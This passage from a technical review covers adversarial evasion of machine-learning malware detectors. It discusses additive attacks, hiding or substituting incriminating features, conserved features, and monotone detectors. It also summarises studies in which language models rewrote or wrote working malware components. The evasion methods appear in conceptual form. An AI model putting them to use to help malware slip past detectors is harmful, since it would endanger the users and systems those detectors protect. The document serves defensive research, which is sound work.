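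The balance was different in TIF, another neural network. After the attack, the share of its malware channels that were on rose slightly, from 46% to 48%, while the share for its benign channels rose from 38% to 51%. All 128 apps still evaded it, which suggests that the attack worked mainly by adding harmless content. These counts are a rough measure because they show only whether a channel is on, not changes in its size.

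Herzog and colleagues separated the two effects more cleanly with a detector that takes the largest contribution to each channel instead of the sum. If an app's strongest feature contributes 3 to a malware channel, the attacker can't cancel it by adding weaker features, and the channel stays at 3. The APG attack still evaded this detector 96.5% of the time. It left the malware channels unchanged and raised the benign ones, which were on in 63% of cases before the attack and 71% after. Preserving the malicious evidence didn't help much, because the last layer could still subtract the benign evidence from it.

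The same reasoning probably applies to MalConv, which keeps only the strongest response to each of its learned patterns. Appended bytes can hardly weaken a response that came from elsewhere in the file, but they can produce strong responses to patterns that count as benign. Fleshman and colleagues describe their attack as adding benign features that overwhelm the classification.

Detectors built from decision trees don't begin with a sum over features, so this account doesn't cover them directly. APG still evaded all three of the unrestricted tree-based detectors in the comparison every time. A simple explanation comes from Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*. A learned detector may contain the equivalent of a rule such as

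A and B and not C ⇒ malware.

An attacker can defeat the rule by adding C, without changing A or B. Kouzemtchenko was writing about neural networks, but a decision tree contains rules of this form, because each of its branches can test whether a feature is absent. Such a rule may work well on ordinary files if malware in the training data rarely has C, but it fails once malware authors have a reason to include C.

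Kouzemtchenko tested the idea by repeating an earlier attack on a neural network trained on Drebin's data. The attack could only add manifest features, such as permissions. The unrestricted network missed about 6% of malware before the attack and 96.7% of the altered malware.

### Why most studies assume an additive attacker

Most research on evading malware detectors lets the attacker add features but not remove them, mainly because additions seldom break a program. Demontis and colleagues call adding a feature "generally a safe operation", especially in an Android manifest, where an extra permission has no effect on what the app already does. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) considers only additions for this reason.

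Additions are also easy to automate. Gimenez and colleagues point out that existing tools can add sections to a Windows program, whereas removing an imported function requires the source code. Many criminals rent or buy their malware and may not have its source code.

Fleshman and colleagues also argue that an attacker has no reason to try anything harder as long as adding content gets malware past detectors. They note that attackers are commonly assumed only to add content. By their count, nine of the ten attacks on PDF detectors in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey by Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, did only that.

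*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) still makes this assumption. It lets the attacker increase feature values but never decrease them, on the grounds that a decrease would break the file. The attacker can change only 17 of 2,381 features in Windows programs, but can add any of 16,978 features to Android apps. However, a decrease does not always break the file, because adding bytes of one value can lower the proportions of other byte values while leaving the program working.

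Critics object that researchers also restrict attackers to adding features because this makes the research easier. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) calls the restriction "a simplifying assumption" and lets its attacker both add and remove features, since real attackers can do both. The way researchers run their experiments gives the objection some support. According to the survey of PDF attacks, most attacks that used optimisation changed only the file's numerical description and never produced a PDF. Researchers typically limited the changes so that a matching file could exist in principle. Allowing only additions is a convenient limit of this kind because it makes a working file plausible without anyone having to build and test one.

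In some cases, the limit on removing features comes from the dataset. *StratDef* (2022) allows both additions and removals for Android apps but only additions for Windows programs. It attributes this to how the Windows dataset's creators extracted its features. A malware author with the actual program wouldn't face that limit.

Other researchers accept that removal is possible but doubt that attackers would choose it. Earlier work allowed removal on the grounds that an attacker can often achieve the same malicious effect in a different way. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) concedes that this might be true but argues that rewriting the program takes "a great deal of effort" compared with adding features. In its tests on features from Drebin, adding benign features evaded the detector more often than removing malicious ones, with only slightly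 more changes on average. If additions work better and take less effort, an attacker facing such a detector has little reason to remove anything.

The additive assumption can also make attackers look stronger than they are. Demontis and colleagues warn that adding many features isn't always feasible. If the detector ignores code that never runs, the attacker has to add them to code that does run, where a mistake may change the program's behaviour. A study that switches features from 0 to 1 leaves out this difficulty.

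For detectors without restrictions, leaving out removal makes little difference to the conclusion. An attacker who can add and remove features can do everything that one who can only add them can, so a detector that fails against additions also fails against the stronger attacker. But if a detector ignores harmless content, an attacker who can only add features will fail however weak the detector is in other ways, so testing only additions can't show whether removal would succeed. Herzog and colleagues leave removal out of their experiments as a matter of scope, but acknowledge that it is feasible in some cases. They describe removing malware features from real apps without breaking the malicious function as an open problem.

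## Why malicious features are hard to remove, and when they are not

If a detector ignores harmless content, an attacker can lower a file's score only by removing incriminating features. Defenders who build such detectors expect this to be difficult because malware usually needs the functions that give it away, but that expectation is reasonable only for some features.

### The argument from function

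Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The program has the feature because it uses it.
2. The altered program must still do its damage.
3. The program can't do that damage without the feature, except at a high cost.
4. The detector records the feature whenever the program uses it.

If all four are true, the attacker must either do a lot of work to reimplement part of the program or give up part of what it does.

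Incer and colleagues apply this reasoning to imported functions. Programs typically import libraries because they use them, so a malware author who drops an import has to get the same functionality another way. Incer and colleagues think this is probably possible but may not be trivial, so they hope only to make evasion too expensive to be profitable.

Attackers must keep the malware working, but this limits them less than it sounds because not every attempt has to succeed. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies EvadeML, an attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. EvadeML can delete or swap parts of a document as well as add to it. It makes random changes and runs each variant in a sandbox to check that the file is still malicious. Many deletions presumably break the file, but the attack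 can discard those variants and continue with the rest.

The other premises depend on the feature and on how the detector extracts it. A program may not need an incriminating feature, or may be able to replace it easily. It may also keep using the feature in a way that the detector no longer records.

### Required, replaceable and incidental features

Some features are part of the malicious function. Ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk, because encrypting them is how it extorts money. Incer and colleagues see no easy way for a ransomware author to avoid these operations. Similarly, an app that makes money from expensive text messages has to send them.

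Other features have a substitute that does the same job. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function. The program still opens the same files, but a detector that counts calls to CreateFile finds fewer of them. Criminals can also replace a network address by moving their server to a new one.

Whether malware needs a feature or can replace it often depends on how broadly the detector defines that feature. Ransomware has to read and write thousands of files, but importing a particular function is only one way to do that. A defender who wants features that are hard to remove should therefore prefer broad descriptions of behaviour, although these are more likely to match benign programs such as backup software, which also reads thousands of files.

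Some features correlate with malice in the training data but have no connection with the malicious function. Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF file names its author, and they attribute such features to the attacker's "laziness". A missing name can be a strong sign of malice, but an attacker can simply add one.

Training does not separate these three kinds of feature. A learning algorithm weights each feature by how well it distinguishes malicious from benign files in the data, so an incidental feature can easily get more weight than a required one. Someone has to find out which features the attacker can change, by reasoning or experiment.

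### Sorting features by the direction of easy change

Incer and colleagues reasoned about each type of feature in an existing malware detector for Windows. All the features were either present or absent, and they asked which changes an attacker could make easily and without risk to the malicious function. There are four possibilities:

- The attacker can't easily change the feature.
- The attacker can easily add it but not remove it.
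- The attacker can easily remove it but not add it.
- The attacker can easily do both.

They dropped features that the attacker can easily change in both directions. The rest are safe to use in a monotone detector, whose malice score never falls when a feature is added. A feature that is easy to remove but hard to add must first be reversed, by replacing its value *x* with 1 − *x*, so that the attacker can only increase it.

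A digital signature from a trusted company is the clearest example of a feature that needs reversing. Anyone can remove the signature from a program, but a malware author will find it hard to obtain one, although some malware has been signed. The reversed feature is 1 if the program lacks the signature. Attackers can also create their own signatures, so Incer and colleagues counted only signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs in the training data and no malicious ones. They then checked by hand that each signer was a well-known, trusted organisation.

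Of the detector's 13 categories of features, they kept eight, one of them only in part.

| Category | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static imports | Kept | The author would need another way to do the same thing |
| Dynamic imports | Kept | The author would need another way to do the same thing |
| File operations | Kept | Removing one may break the malware |
| Operations on other processes | Kept | Removing one may break the malware |
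| Changes to the Windows registry | Kept | The malware may rely on them to stay installed |
| Digital signatures | Kept for trusted signers | Malware authors can't easily obtain one |
| Packer detection | Kept as one feature | Attackers who pack their malware have a reason to |
| Results of heuristic tools | Partly kept | Only some change in a single direction |
| Metadata in the file header | Dropped | Easy to change |
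| Other file properties, such as section hashes | Dropped | Easy to change |
| Network addresses | Dropped | Easy to change |
| Names of mutexes | Dropped | Easy to change or remove |
| Sequences of Windows function calls | Dropped | Extra calls probably break up the sequence |

Some malware sets a named marker, called a mutex, to avoid infecting the same computer twice. The malware may need a marker, but almost any name will do. Sequences of function calls are a less obvious case. If a detector looks for call A followed directly by call B, an attacker can remove that feature by adding a harmless call between them, and the program still makes both original calls.

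Incer and colleagues also redefined several features to make them harder to remove. A Windows program can list a function in its import table (a static import) or load it while running (a dynamic import), and an attacker can easily switch from one to the other. With separate features, the switch removes the static import and adds a dynamic one. Incer and colleagues therefore merged the two:

x(merged) = max[ x(static), x(dynamic) ].

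Switching from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the merged feature at 1. To set it to 0, the attacker has to stop importing the function altogether.

Incer and colleagues treated packers in a similar way. A packer stores a program in compressed or encrypted form, and the original detector had a separate feature for each known packer. An attacker could remove one of these features by switching packers. The new detector has a single feature that is 1 if it detects any packer. For file operations, they replaced exact counts with thresholds, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files. An attacker can open extra files, but that only pushes the program past more thresholds.

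Gimenez and colleagues automate this kind of merging. In the earlier example, replacing one call to CreateFile with its equivalent changes the two counts by −1 and +1, so the sum stays the same. The first layer of their neural network learns such combinations from examples of attacks. The method doesn't need an expert to list the substitutes, but it can't protect against a substitution missing from the examples.

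Incer and colleagues kept about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features, and using only these lowered the detection rate. They selected the features by judgement and didn't try to remove any of them from real programs. They write, for example, that removing a registry operation "may not be easy" because the malware might depend on it.

Their own results give some reason for doubt. In one ranking of the features the monotone detector used most often, a reputation score from the security company Symantec came first and the packer feature second. Most of the next features were imports of common Windows libraries, led by one for drawing graphics. A malicious program may well use this library to display a window, but it can probably steal passwords without displaying anything. In that case, the import is hard to remove only if the malware's author wants to keep the window.

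### Conserved features in PDF files

Tong and colleagues ran experiments to find features that are hard to remove. They call a feature conserved if changing it on its own destroys the malicious function. They studied detectors that check a PDF file for the presence or absence of each feature in a list. A PDF file consists of linked objects, such as pages, images and scripts. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which paths through these links a file contains.

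To find the conserved features, they deleted one object at a time from a malicious file, ran the rest of the file in a sandbox and checked whether it still behaved maliciously. If it did, the corresponding feature was not conserved. For the remaining features, they replaced the object with one from a benign file and ran the test again. A feature counted as conserved for that file only if both deletion and replacement stopped the malicious behaviour.

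The necessary features differed from file to file, so Tong and colleagues combined the results into a single list. They dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one. This left only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features, seven of Hidost's 961, and four of the 135 in a version of a third detector, PDFRate.

Several conserved features concern scripts, such as a path to JavaScript code that runs when someone opens the document. Others are ordinary parts of a PDF file, such as its list of pages. Benign files have pages too, so a feature the attacker needs can still be of little use for identifying malicious files.

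Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, and only three of them were conserved. The method had to select 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

They then used the conserved features to harden the detectors by retraining. In this procedure, a simulated attacker changes the feature lists of known malware until the detector classifies them as benign. The defender adds these altered lists to the training data, labelled as malicious, trains the detector again and repeats the process. If x(M) is the original list and *x* the altered one, the simulated attacker minimises

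f(x) + λ c(x(M), x),

where *f* is the malice score, *c* measures how much has changed and λ sets the penalty for change. Tong and colleagues added one constraint: the attacker may not change any conserved feature.

They tested the results by running EvadeML on 100 malicious files. The table gives the share of files for which the attack failed.

| Detector | Without retraining | Retrained, all features changeable | Retrained, conserved features fixed |
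|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% |

A detector becomes stronger when the attack used to train it is more restricted, probably because many of the changes made by an unrestricted attack would break a real file. The detector then learns to handle impossible files and probably relies less on the features that real malware must keep. Keeping these conserved features unchanged during training also reduced errors on unaltered files.

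Tong and colleagues also retrained the detectors on files that EvadeML had produced. EvadeML then failed on 96% of files for SL2013 and 98% for Hidost. But most of the detectors retrained this way failed completely against another attack, MalGAN, which only adds features. The detectors retrained with fixed conserved features withstood MalGAN every time.

But a detector can't rely on conserved features alone. One that used only SL2013's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on every file, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 4%, which is far too high for practical use. Other attacks got past detectors of this kind. One placed malicious scripts in parts of the document for which SL2013 and Hidost had no feature. Another exploited a flaw in how PDFRate extracts features, so PDFRate missed keywords that were still in the file. Against this attack, the detector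 that used only conserved features missed every altered file, while the retrained one, which used all its features, still caught 98%.

These two attacks didn't remove anything the malware needed. The scripts were still in the files and still ran, but the detectors no longer recorded them.

### Hiding a feature while keeping the behaviour

The main objection to the argument from function is that an attacker can hide a feature from a static detector without giving up or reimplementing any function. A static detector doesn't run the program, so it can record only what the file shows. Packing, the simplest example, stores the original code and imports in a form that static analysis can't read, and the program restores them when it runs. Obfuscation, which disguises code without changing what it does, can hide individual function calls or text strings.

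The guarantees of monotone detectors don't cover this kind of change. Herzog and colleagues, for example, assume that

E(z) ⊆ E(z′),

where E(z) is the set of features extracted from the original program and E(z′) the set extracted from the altered one. In other words, every feature found before the attack is still there afterwards. Hiding a single feature violates the condition, which is why their experiments leave out removal. They regard removal that keeps the malware working as an open problem.

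Recent work suggests the problem is at least partly solved for Android. *DroidBreaker* presents an attack that adds features and hides existing ones, including function calls, permissions and web addresses. To test it, *DroidBreaker* ran 50 pairs of original and altered apps on a phone and recorded the system functions each app called. An altered app passed only if it didn't crash and still made all the calls recorded for the original. In the main experiments, 46 of the 50 passed, and the paper attributes the four failures to problems with its software tools.

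By contrast, only eight of 50 apps produced by an older attack that also hid features passed the same test, and 30 crashed. Much of the damage came from programming errors in the attack, so these results are weak evidence that hiding features tends to break a program.

Adding content wasn't always safe either. AdvDroidZero, which only adds content, passed in 28 of 50 cases. Whether an attack keeps an app working therefore depends heavily on how well the attack is built, not just on whether it adds or removes features.

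With full knowledge of the detector, *DroidBreaker* evaded Drebin for all 100 test apps, changing an average of one feature per app. It also evaded a hardened version of Drebin, which limits the size of each weight, for every app, but needed 6.2 changes on average. On average, 27% of the commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. These results combine hiding features with adding them, so they don't show how well hiding alone would work.

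### Running the program and penalising concealment

One reply to the objection is dynamic analysis. A packed program has to unpack itself before it can do anything, and a disguised function call still has to reach the function, so recording what the program does reveals both. This is another advantage of merging static and dynamic imports. If packing hides an import from static analysis but the sandbox records the function when the program loads it, the merged feature stays at 1.

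The reply works only if the malware acts maliciously while it is being observed, and some malware is written to avoid doing so. Other behaviour may not occur during the test. According to *DroidBreaker*, malicious code in Android apps often runs in the background without visible signs, and tools that tap the screen at random exercise only a small part of an app. Even a required feature will be missing from the record if the program never performs the corresponding action during the test.

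Running every file in a sandbox would also take a lot of computing time, so a defender might run only those that static analysis flags as suspicious. Malware that hides its features from static analysis might then never reach the sandbox.

The other reply is to treat concealment as evidence of malice, as Incer and colleagues do with their single packer feature. They reason that an attacker can easily start using a packer but will be reluctant to stop, because unpacked malware may be easier for antivirus software to detect.

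Choosing the right weight for such a feature is hard. Without any credit for harmless features, the toy detector gives a malicious file with features A and B a score of 3.5, above the threshold of 2. If packing hides both features and the detector adds 1 for packing, the score falls to 1 and the file passes. The detector is still monotone, but packing adds one feature and removes two. If the detector adds 2 for packing instead, it catches every packed malicious file but also flags every benign program that uses a packer.

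Some legitimate developers pack their programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, so treating packing as a sign of malware could cause many false alarms. Incer and colleagues don't report how many of the benign files in their data were packed. Their feature also depends on three tools that look for signs of packing. If an attacker uses a packer that none of them recognises, the detector may lose the hidden features without recording that the program is packed.

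### Access to source code

How hard a malicious feature is to remove also depends on who is removing it. The author of a Windows program can edit its source code, replace a function and recompile it. A criminal who has rented or bought only the finished program would have to alter its machine code, which is much riskier.

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand with such criminals in mind. These include the number of imported functions and the number of sections in the file, which are easy to increase but hard to reduce without the source code. A monotone detector that uses these features is guaranteed to withstand attackers who can only increase them. The guarantee doesn't cover the malware's author, who can write a version with fewer imports.

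The distinction offers limited protection, because a seller with the source code can change the program once and supply the new version to every customer. *LLMalMorph* (2025), a study of automated rewriting, notes that malware source code is harder to obtain than finished programs, but that some criminals use leaked code or modify open-source malware. Android apps are also easier to alter without the source, because standard tools can convert their code into a readable form and then rebuild the app, as *DroidBreaker* does.

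### Rewriting malware with language models

If language models make it easy to rewrite malicious code without breaking it, removing a replaceable feature may no longer be hard, even when it means reimplementing part of the program. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, although they measure different things.

*LLMalMorph* tested whether a freely available language model could rewrite existing malware. The model rewrote the source code of ten Windows malware programs function by function, producing 618 variants. Some rewrites replaced calls to Windows functions with equivalent ones, the kind of substitution that Incer and colleagues expected to take some effort.

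About 73% of the rewritten variants had a lower detection rate than the original. For three of the more complex programs, though, the share of antivirus products that flagged the file fell by an average of only 10–15% relative to the original, so most products that caught the original still caught the variants. A learned detector did worse, missing up to 91% of the variants of some programs.

For each of four programs examined, at least 66% of the evasive variants still worked. The process wasn't fully automatic, because when a rewritten program failed to compile, a coauthor who was an expert on evading malware detectors corrected the errors by hand. This probably took much less work than rewriting the malware would have, but it still required someone who could program.

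*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) removed the human from the process. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model released in 2026, write small programs that find files, encrypt them and send them to another computer. Other instances of the model tested the parts, and the system sent errors back for correction until everything worked. Each working program cost between $0.41 and $0.73. The higher figure applied when the model had to make every program different from the earlier ones.

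The programs varied widely in structure, but a single static signature detected all of them. The model had written each program in four parts, and the code connecting the parts hardly changed. This weakness may not last, and Hortea and colleagues warn that malware written in one piece could be a greater risk. They also tried seven small models that an attacker could run on an ordinary computer. The largest produced a working version of one of the four parts in only 5.1% of attempts, and the others did worse. More capable models have appeared since these experiments, so the cost and the failure rate have probably fallen.

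Rewriting can also make detectors that look at a program's structure less accurate. In *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that use a map of which functions in an app call which others, sometimes along with a numerical summary of each function's code. Accuracy fell by more than 60% in some cases on malware rewritten by language models.

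The classifiers had to identify each malicious app's family, and a wrong answer could be another malware family, so this result doesn't mean that 60% of the malware would have passed as benign. Tran and colleagues also used a language model to write new variants for training, which improved accuracy on rewritten malware by up to 10%. They instructed the model to preserve what each function did, but had no formal guarantee that it succeeded.

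These studies weaken the claim that reimplementation takes a lot of work, at least for attackers who have the source code or are writing new malware. But not every feature can be removed. All of Hortea and colleagues' programs still had to find files, encrypt them and send them over a network, and the tests rejected any that didn't. A detector that records those actions when the program runs would have the same evidence against each version, however different the code. Hortea and colleagues didn't test whether their programs could evade such dynamic analysis.

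## Detectors that count only evidence of malice

Adding harmless content to malware can help it evade detection because most learned detectors let that content lower the file's malice score. A defender can rule this out by training a monotone detector, which uses one-sided evidence. Adding a feature to a file or increasing a feature's value can raise this detector's score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

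### The definition and the guarantee

Let *x* and *x′* be the numerical descriptions of two files. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is larger in *x* than in *x′*. A score *f* is monotone if, for every such pair,

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Incer and colleagues use this definition for malware detectors. When each feature is either present or absent, x ≤ x′ means that the second file has every feature of the first and possibly more.

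The protection against additive attacks follows in one step. Suppose the detector flags every file that scores at least *t*, and it flags *x*. If an attacker only adds features, the new description *x′* satisfies x ≤ x′, so

t ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x′),

and the detector flags the altered file too. The argument doesn't depend on which features the attacker adds or how many. It therefore holds even for a white-box attacker.

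A monotone detector can still combine features in complicated ways. Kouzemtchenko points out that if each feature is either present or absent, a network restricted in this way amounts to a monotone Boolean function, which can use "and" and "or" but not "not". The detector can therefore learn that A and B together indicate malware even if neither does alone, but it can't learn the earlier rule "A and B and not C". Being monotone isn't enough to make a detector useful, since a detector that gives every file the same score is also monotone.

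A defender can also impose the constraint on only selected features. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines monotonicity for one feature at a time, so that the score must not fall if that feature increases and all the others stay the same. The direction can also be reversed. In the paper's detector of Twitter spam accounts, for example, the score must not rise as the number of followers increases, because an account with many followers is expensive to buy. A detector that is monotone in only some features withstands an attacker who only increases those features, but not one who can change the others.

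Chen and colleagues call monotonicity a global property because it holds for all possible inputs. Defences based on the norm ball usually provide local guarantees, which researchers check around one test example at a time. Because malware changes constantly, a good result on the test examples may not carry over to new files. With a monotone detector, the inequality holds for new files as well.

### Weighted sums without negative weights

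Fleshman and colleagues explain the idea with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weight for each feature, much as Drebin does. The detector flags a file if

Σ wᵢxᵢ + b ≥ 0,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the file has feature *i* and 0 otherwise, *wᵢ* is the feature's weight, and the bias *b* is a constant that is the same for every file.

Now suppose that no weight is negative. The sum can't fall below zero, so if *b* were zero or more, the detector would flag every file. To tell files apart it needs a negative bias, and the condition for flagging a file becomes

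Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ |b|.

The size of the bias acts as the threshold. A file with no features has a sum of 0 and passes as benign, and the detector flags a file only when the sum shows enough evidence of malice. Adding feature *i* raises the sum by *wᵢ*, which is zero or more, so adding features can't bring a flagged file back below the threshold. The same is true of counts and other nonnegative features.

Training would normally give negative weights to features typical of benign files, but the constraint keeps those weights at or near zero. These features still have an indirect influence, because the benign files in the training data help determine the bias. After training, though, finding such a feature in a new file has little or no effect on the verdict.

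The toy detector from earlier adds 2 for feature A and 1.5 for feature B, subtracts 1 for each harmless feature, and flags files that score 2 or more. Setting the weights of the harmless features to zero makes it monotone.

| Change to a file with A and B | Original score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Add two harmless features | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Add a hundred harmless features | −96.5 | 3.5 |
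| Lose B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lose B and add one harmless feature | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lose A | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Adding features no longer has any effect, either alone or combined with removing B. Removing A still gets the file past the detector, as before.

### Training under the constraint

Training a weighted sum adjusts its weights in many small steps, and the simplest way to keep them from going negative is to reset any negative weight to zero after each step. If a step lowers a weight from 0.05 to −0.03, for example, the program sets it to 0. Fleshman and colleagues trained their restricted detectors this way. Every malicious file evaded their ordinary byte-sequence detector after 41 additions, but none evaded the restricted version.

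Another method makes negative weights impossible from the start. It writes each weight as

w = log(1 + e^θ),

which is positive for any value of θ, and lets training change θ freely. Herzog and colleagues use this formula in the final layer of one of their detectors.

Decision trees have no weights for individual features, so the constraint has to apply to their branches. Suppose a tree splits files by whether they have feature A, and each branch ends in a number that contributes to the score. If this is the only split, the number for files with A only has to be at least as large as the number for files without it. But further splits below could produce new numbers that reverse this order.

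XGBoost, the program that Incer and colleagues used, prevents this by bounding the values in each tree and passing the bounds down to every subtree. For example, it might require everything below the "absent" branch to stay at or below 0.5 and everything below the "present" branch to stay at or above 0.5. Adding A then can't lower the tree's output, wherever the file ends up in the tree. The detector's score is the sum of about a thousand such outputs, so adding A can't lower the score either. XGBoost sets the bounds as it builds each tree and doesn't revise them later, so it may miss some monotone trees that would fit the data better.

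In a neural network, the ban on negative weights normally applies to every layer. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed function that never falls when its input rises, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Adding a feature to a file therefore can't lower any total in the first layer, so it can't lower the totals in later layers or the final score. The constants added to these totals can have either sign, because they are the same for every file.

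Kouzemtchenko trained a network on Drebin's data and allowed it no negative weights. The attack that had made the ordinary network miss 96.7% of altered malware failed on every file. Hoping for a more accurate detector, he then tried penalising negative weights during training instead of forbidding them. The best of these networks did worse than the fully restricted one on every measure. Kouzemtchenko suspected that this was because a tiny negative weight receives only a tiny penalty, even though a later layer can magnify its effect. For example, a weight of −0.01 followed by one of 100 has a combined effect of −1. He tried two ways of penalising the combined effect instead, but neither helped much.

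The same paper shows why a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. Kouzemtchenko also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of the first. The second network seemed to resist the attack, mainly because distillation hides the gradient that the attack follows. But it misclassified 95.3% of the files that had been altered to fool the ordinary network. A monotone network's resistance doesn't depend on hiding the gradient, since no set of additions lowers its score, however the attacker finds them.

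Chen and colleagues enforce monotonicity by repeatedly checking a detector and retraining it. One of their examples detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many background processes called web workers, so the score should never fall as the number of workers rises. After a round of ordinary training, a program called a verifier searches for violations. In the example, it finds that a site with one worker scores higher than an otherwise identical site with three. Training then continues with the added constraint that the first score not exceed the second, and the verifier checks again. When it finds no more violations, it has proved that the property holds for all inputs. This method is more complex than clipping weights, but it also works for properties other than monotonicity.

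### Restricting only the last layer

Restricting only the final layer of a neural network, which produces the score, is not enough. Fleshman and colleagues write that a network is safe if neither the inputs to its final layer nor that layer's weights are negative. But those inputs can still fall without becoming negative, and that can lower the score.

Consider a network with one inner unit,

h = max(0, 3a − c₁ − c₂ − c₃),

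where *a* is an incriminating feature and the three *c*'s are harmless ones. The final score is simply *h*, and the detector flags files that score 2 or more. The input to the last layer is never negative, and its only weight is 1. A file with *a* alone scores 3, so the detector flags it. After the attacker adds the three harmless features, *h* is 0 and the file passes. The harmless features have cancelled the malicious evidence before it reaches the restricted layer. Fleshman and colleagues avoided the problem in practice because they restricted every layer of their malware detectors.

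Herzog and colleagues measured the difference on DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same kind of features as Drebin. They compared the ordinary network with two versions, one with no negative weights in its last layer and one with no negative weights in any layer. The table shows what share of the detected malware each network classified as benign after each attack.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Last layer restricted | Every layer restricted |
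|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Random | 49.5% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Informed Random | 76.8% | 70.2% | 0% |
| AdvDroidZero | 30.2% | 37.9% | 0% |
| EvadeDroid | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0% |
| APG | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Restricting only the last layer made the detector less accurate and gave almost no protection. Two of the attacks did slightly better than against the ordinary network, and APG, which uses full knowledge of the detector, succeeded every time.

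The last layer is enough only if its inputs can't fall when the attacker adds content. Herzog and colleagues built a detector called MalSets on this principle, by restricting the last layer of the detector described earlier that takes the largest contribution to each channel instead of the sum. If *S* is the app's set of features and *o* the set that the attacker adds, the resulting channels are

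r(S ∪ o) = max[ r(S), r(o) ] ≥ r(S).

Since additions can't lower any channel, the earlier layers of MalSets, which process each feature separately, can use negative weights freely.

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets or the other monotone detectors tested, which included a weighted sum and a set of boosted trees. This result follows from the mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the researchers implemented the monotonicity constraint correctly. Herzog and colleagues calculated the altered feature lists instead of building the apps, so the experiment couldn't show whether adding content to a real app might remove a feature.

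### Features that fall when content is added

Monotonicity concerns the relation between features and score, but an attacker changes files. Gimenez and colleagues therefore include the step from file to features in their definition. Let *M* be the set of changes that the attacker can make, and write P ≤ P′ (relative to *M*) if some sequence of these changes turns program *P* into program *P′*. With φ as the feature mapping, *f* as the score and τ as the threshold, a detector is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′,

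f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

In other words, no permitted sequence of changes turns a flagged program into an unflagged one.

Their first proposition shows that a detector is robust if it meets two conditions. The feature mapping φ must be monotone, meaning that the attacker's changes never lower any feature, and the classifier f that scores the features must be monotone too. If an attacker can change program P into P′, written P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) by the first condition, so f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)) by the second. Meeting only one condition does not guarantee robustness.

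The second proposition is the converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier preceded by a suitable processing step. A simple version of the argument uses the detector's own verdict as the processed feature. Let *v* be 1 for a flagged program and 0 for any other. Because the detector is robust, the attacker can't change *v* from 1 to 0, so *v* can only rise. A classifier that flags a program when *v* is 1 is monotone in *v* and gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

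Gimenez and colleagues' own proof ranks programs by score and assumes that a robust detector's score never falls. But their definition of robustness applies only to the verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a score could drop from 0.9 to 0.6 and the detector would still be robust. Using verdicts instead of scores in the proof closes this gap.

The second proposition means that a defender who wants complete protection against a given set of changes can, in principle, consider only monotone classifiers without losing any accuracy. It doesn't help the defender find the right features, because the argument starts from an existing robust detector. It also doesn't imply that a robust detector must be monotone in its original features.

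Gimenez and colleagues showed what can happen when the classifier is monotone but the features are not. They trained several detectors twice, once with EMBER's features and once with their 40 hand-picked ones. EMBER's public dataset contains only feature values, so they computed both sets from another collection of actual Windows files. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had correctly flagged, limiting each attack to 60 seconds.

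The paper defines robustness as the share of decisions that at least one attack evaded, but this must be a mistake, because the paper reports 100% robustness for detectors that it describes as never evaded. In the table, robustness therefore means the share of files that withstood all eight attacks.

| Detector | EMBER features | Hand-picked features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 82.0% | 100% |
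| Monotone neural network | 71.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 73.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0% | 93.5% |

With EMBER's features, the monotone network withstood fewer attacks than the ordinary one, probably because many of these features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding content. Suppose 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes have the value 65, and a monotone detector gives this proportion a weight of 10. If the attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the proportion falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and its contribution to the score falls from 2 to 1.

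This explains why the monotone network was vulnerable, but not why it did worse than the ordinary one. The constraint may have made it depend more heavily on features whose values can be lowered by adding content to a file. The two versions of the boosted trees differ by only 1.5 percentage points, or three files, which is too little to interpret.

The hand-picked features made every detector harder to evade, and the ordinary network did as well with them as the monotone models. The experiment therefore can't show that monotonicity added anything beyond the choice of features. But the monotone models have a guarantee, while the ordinary network only withstood eight particular attacks for a minute each and might fail against a better one.

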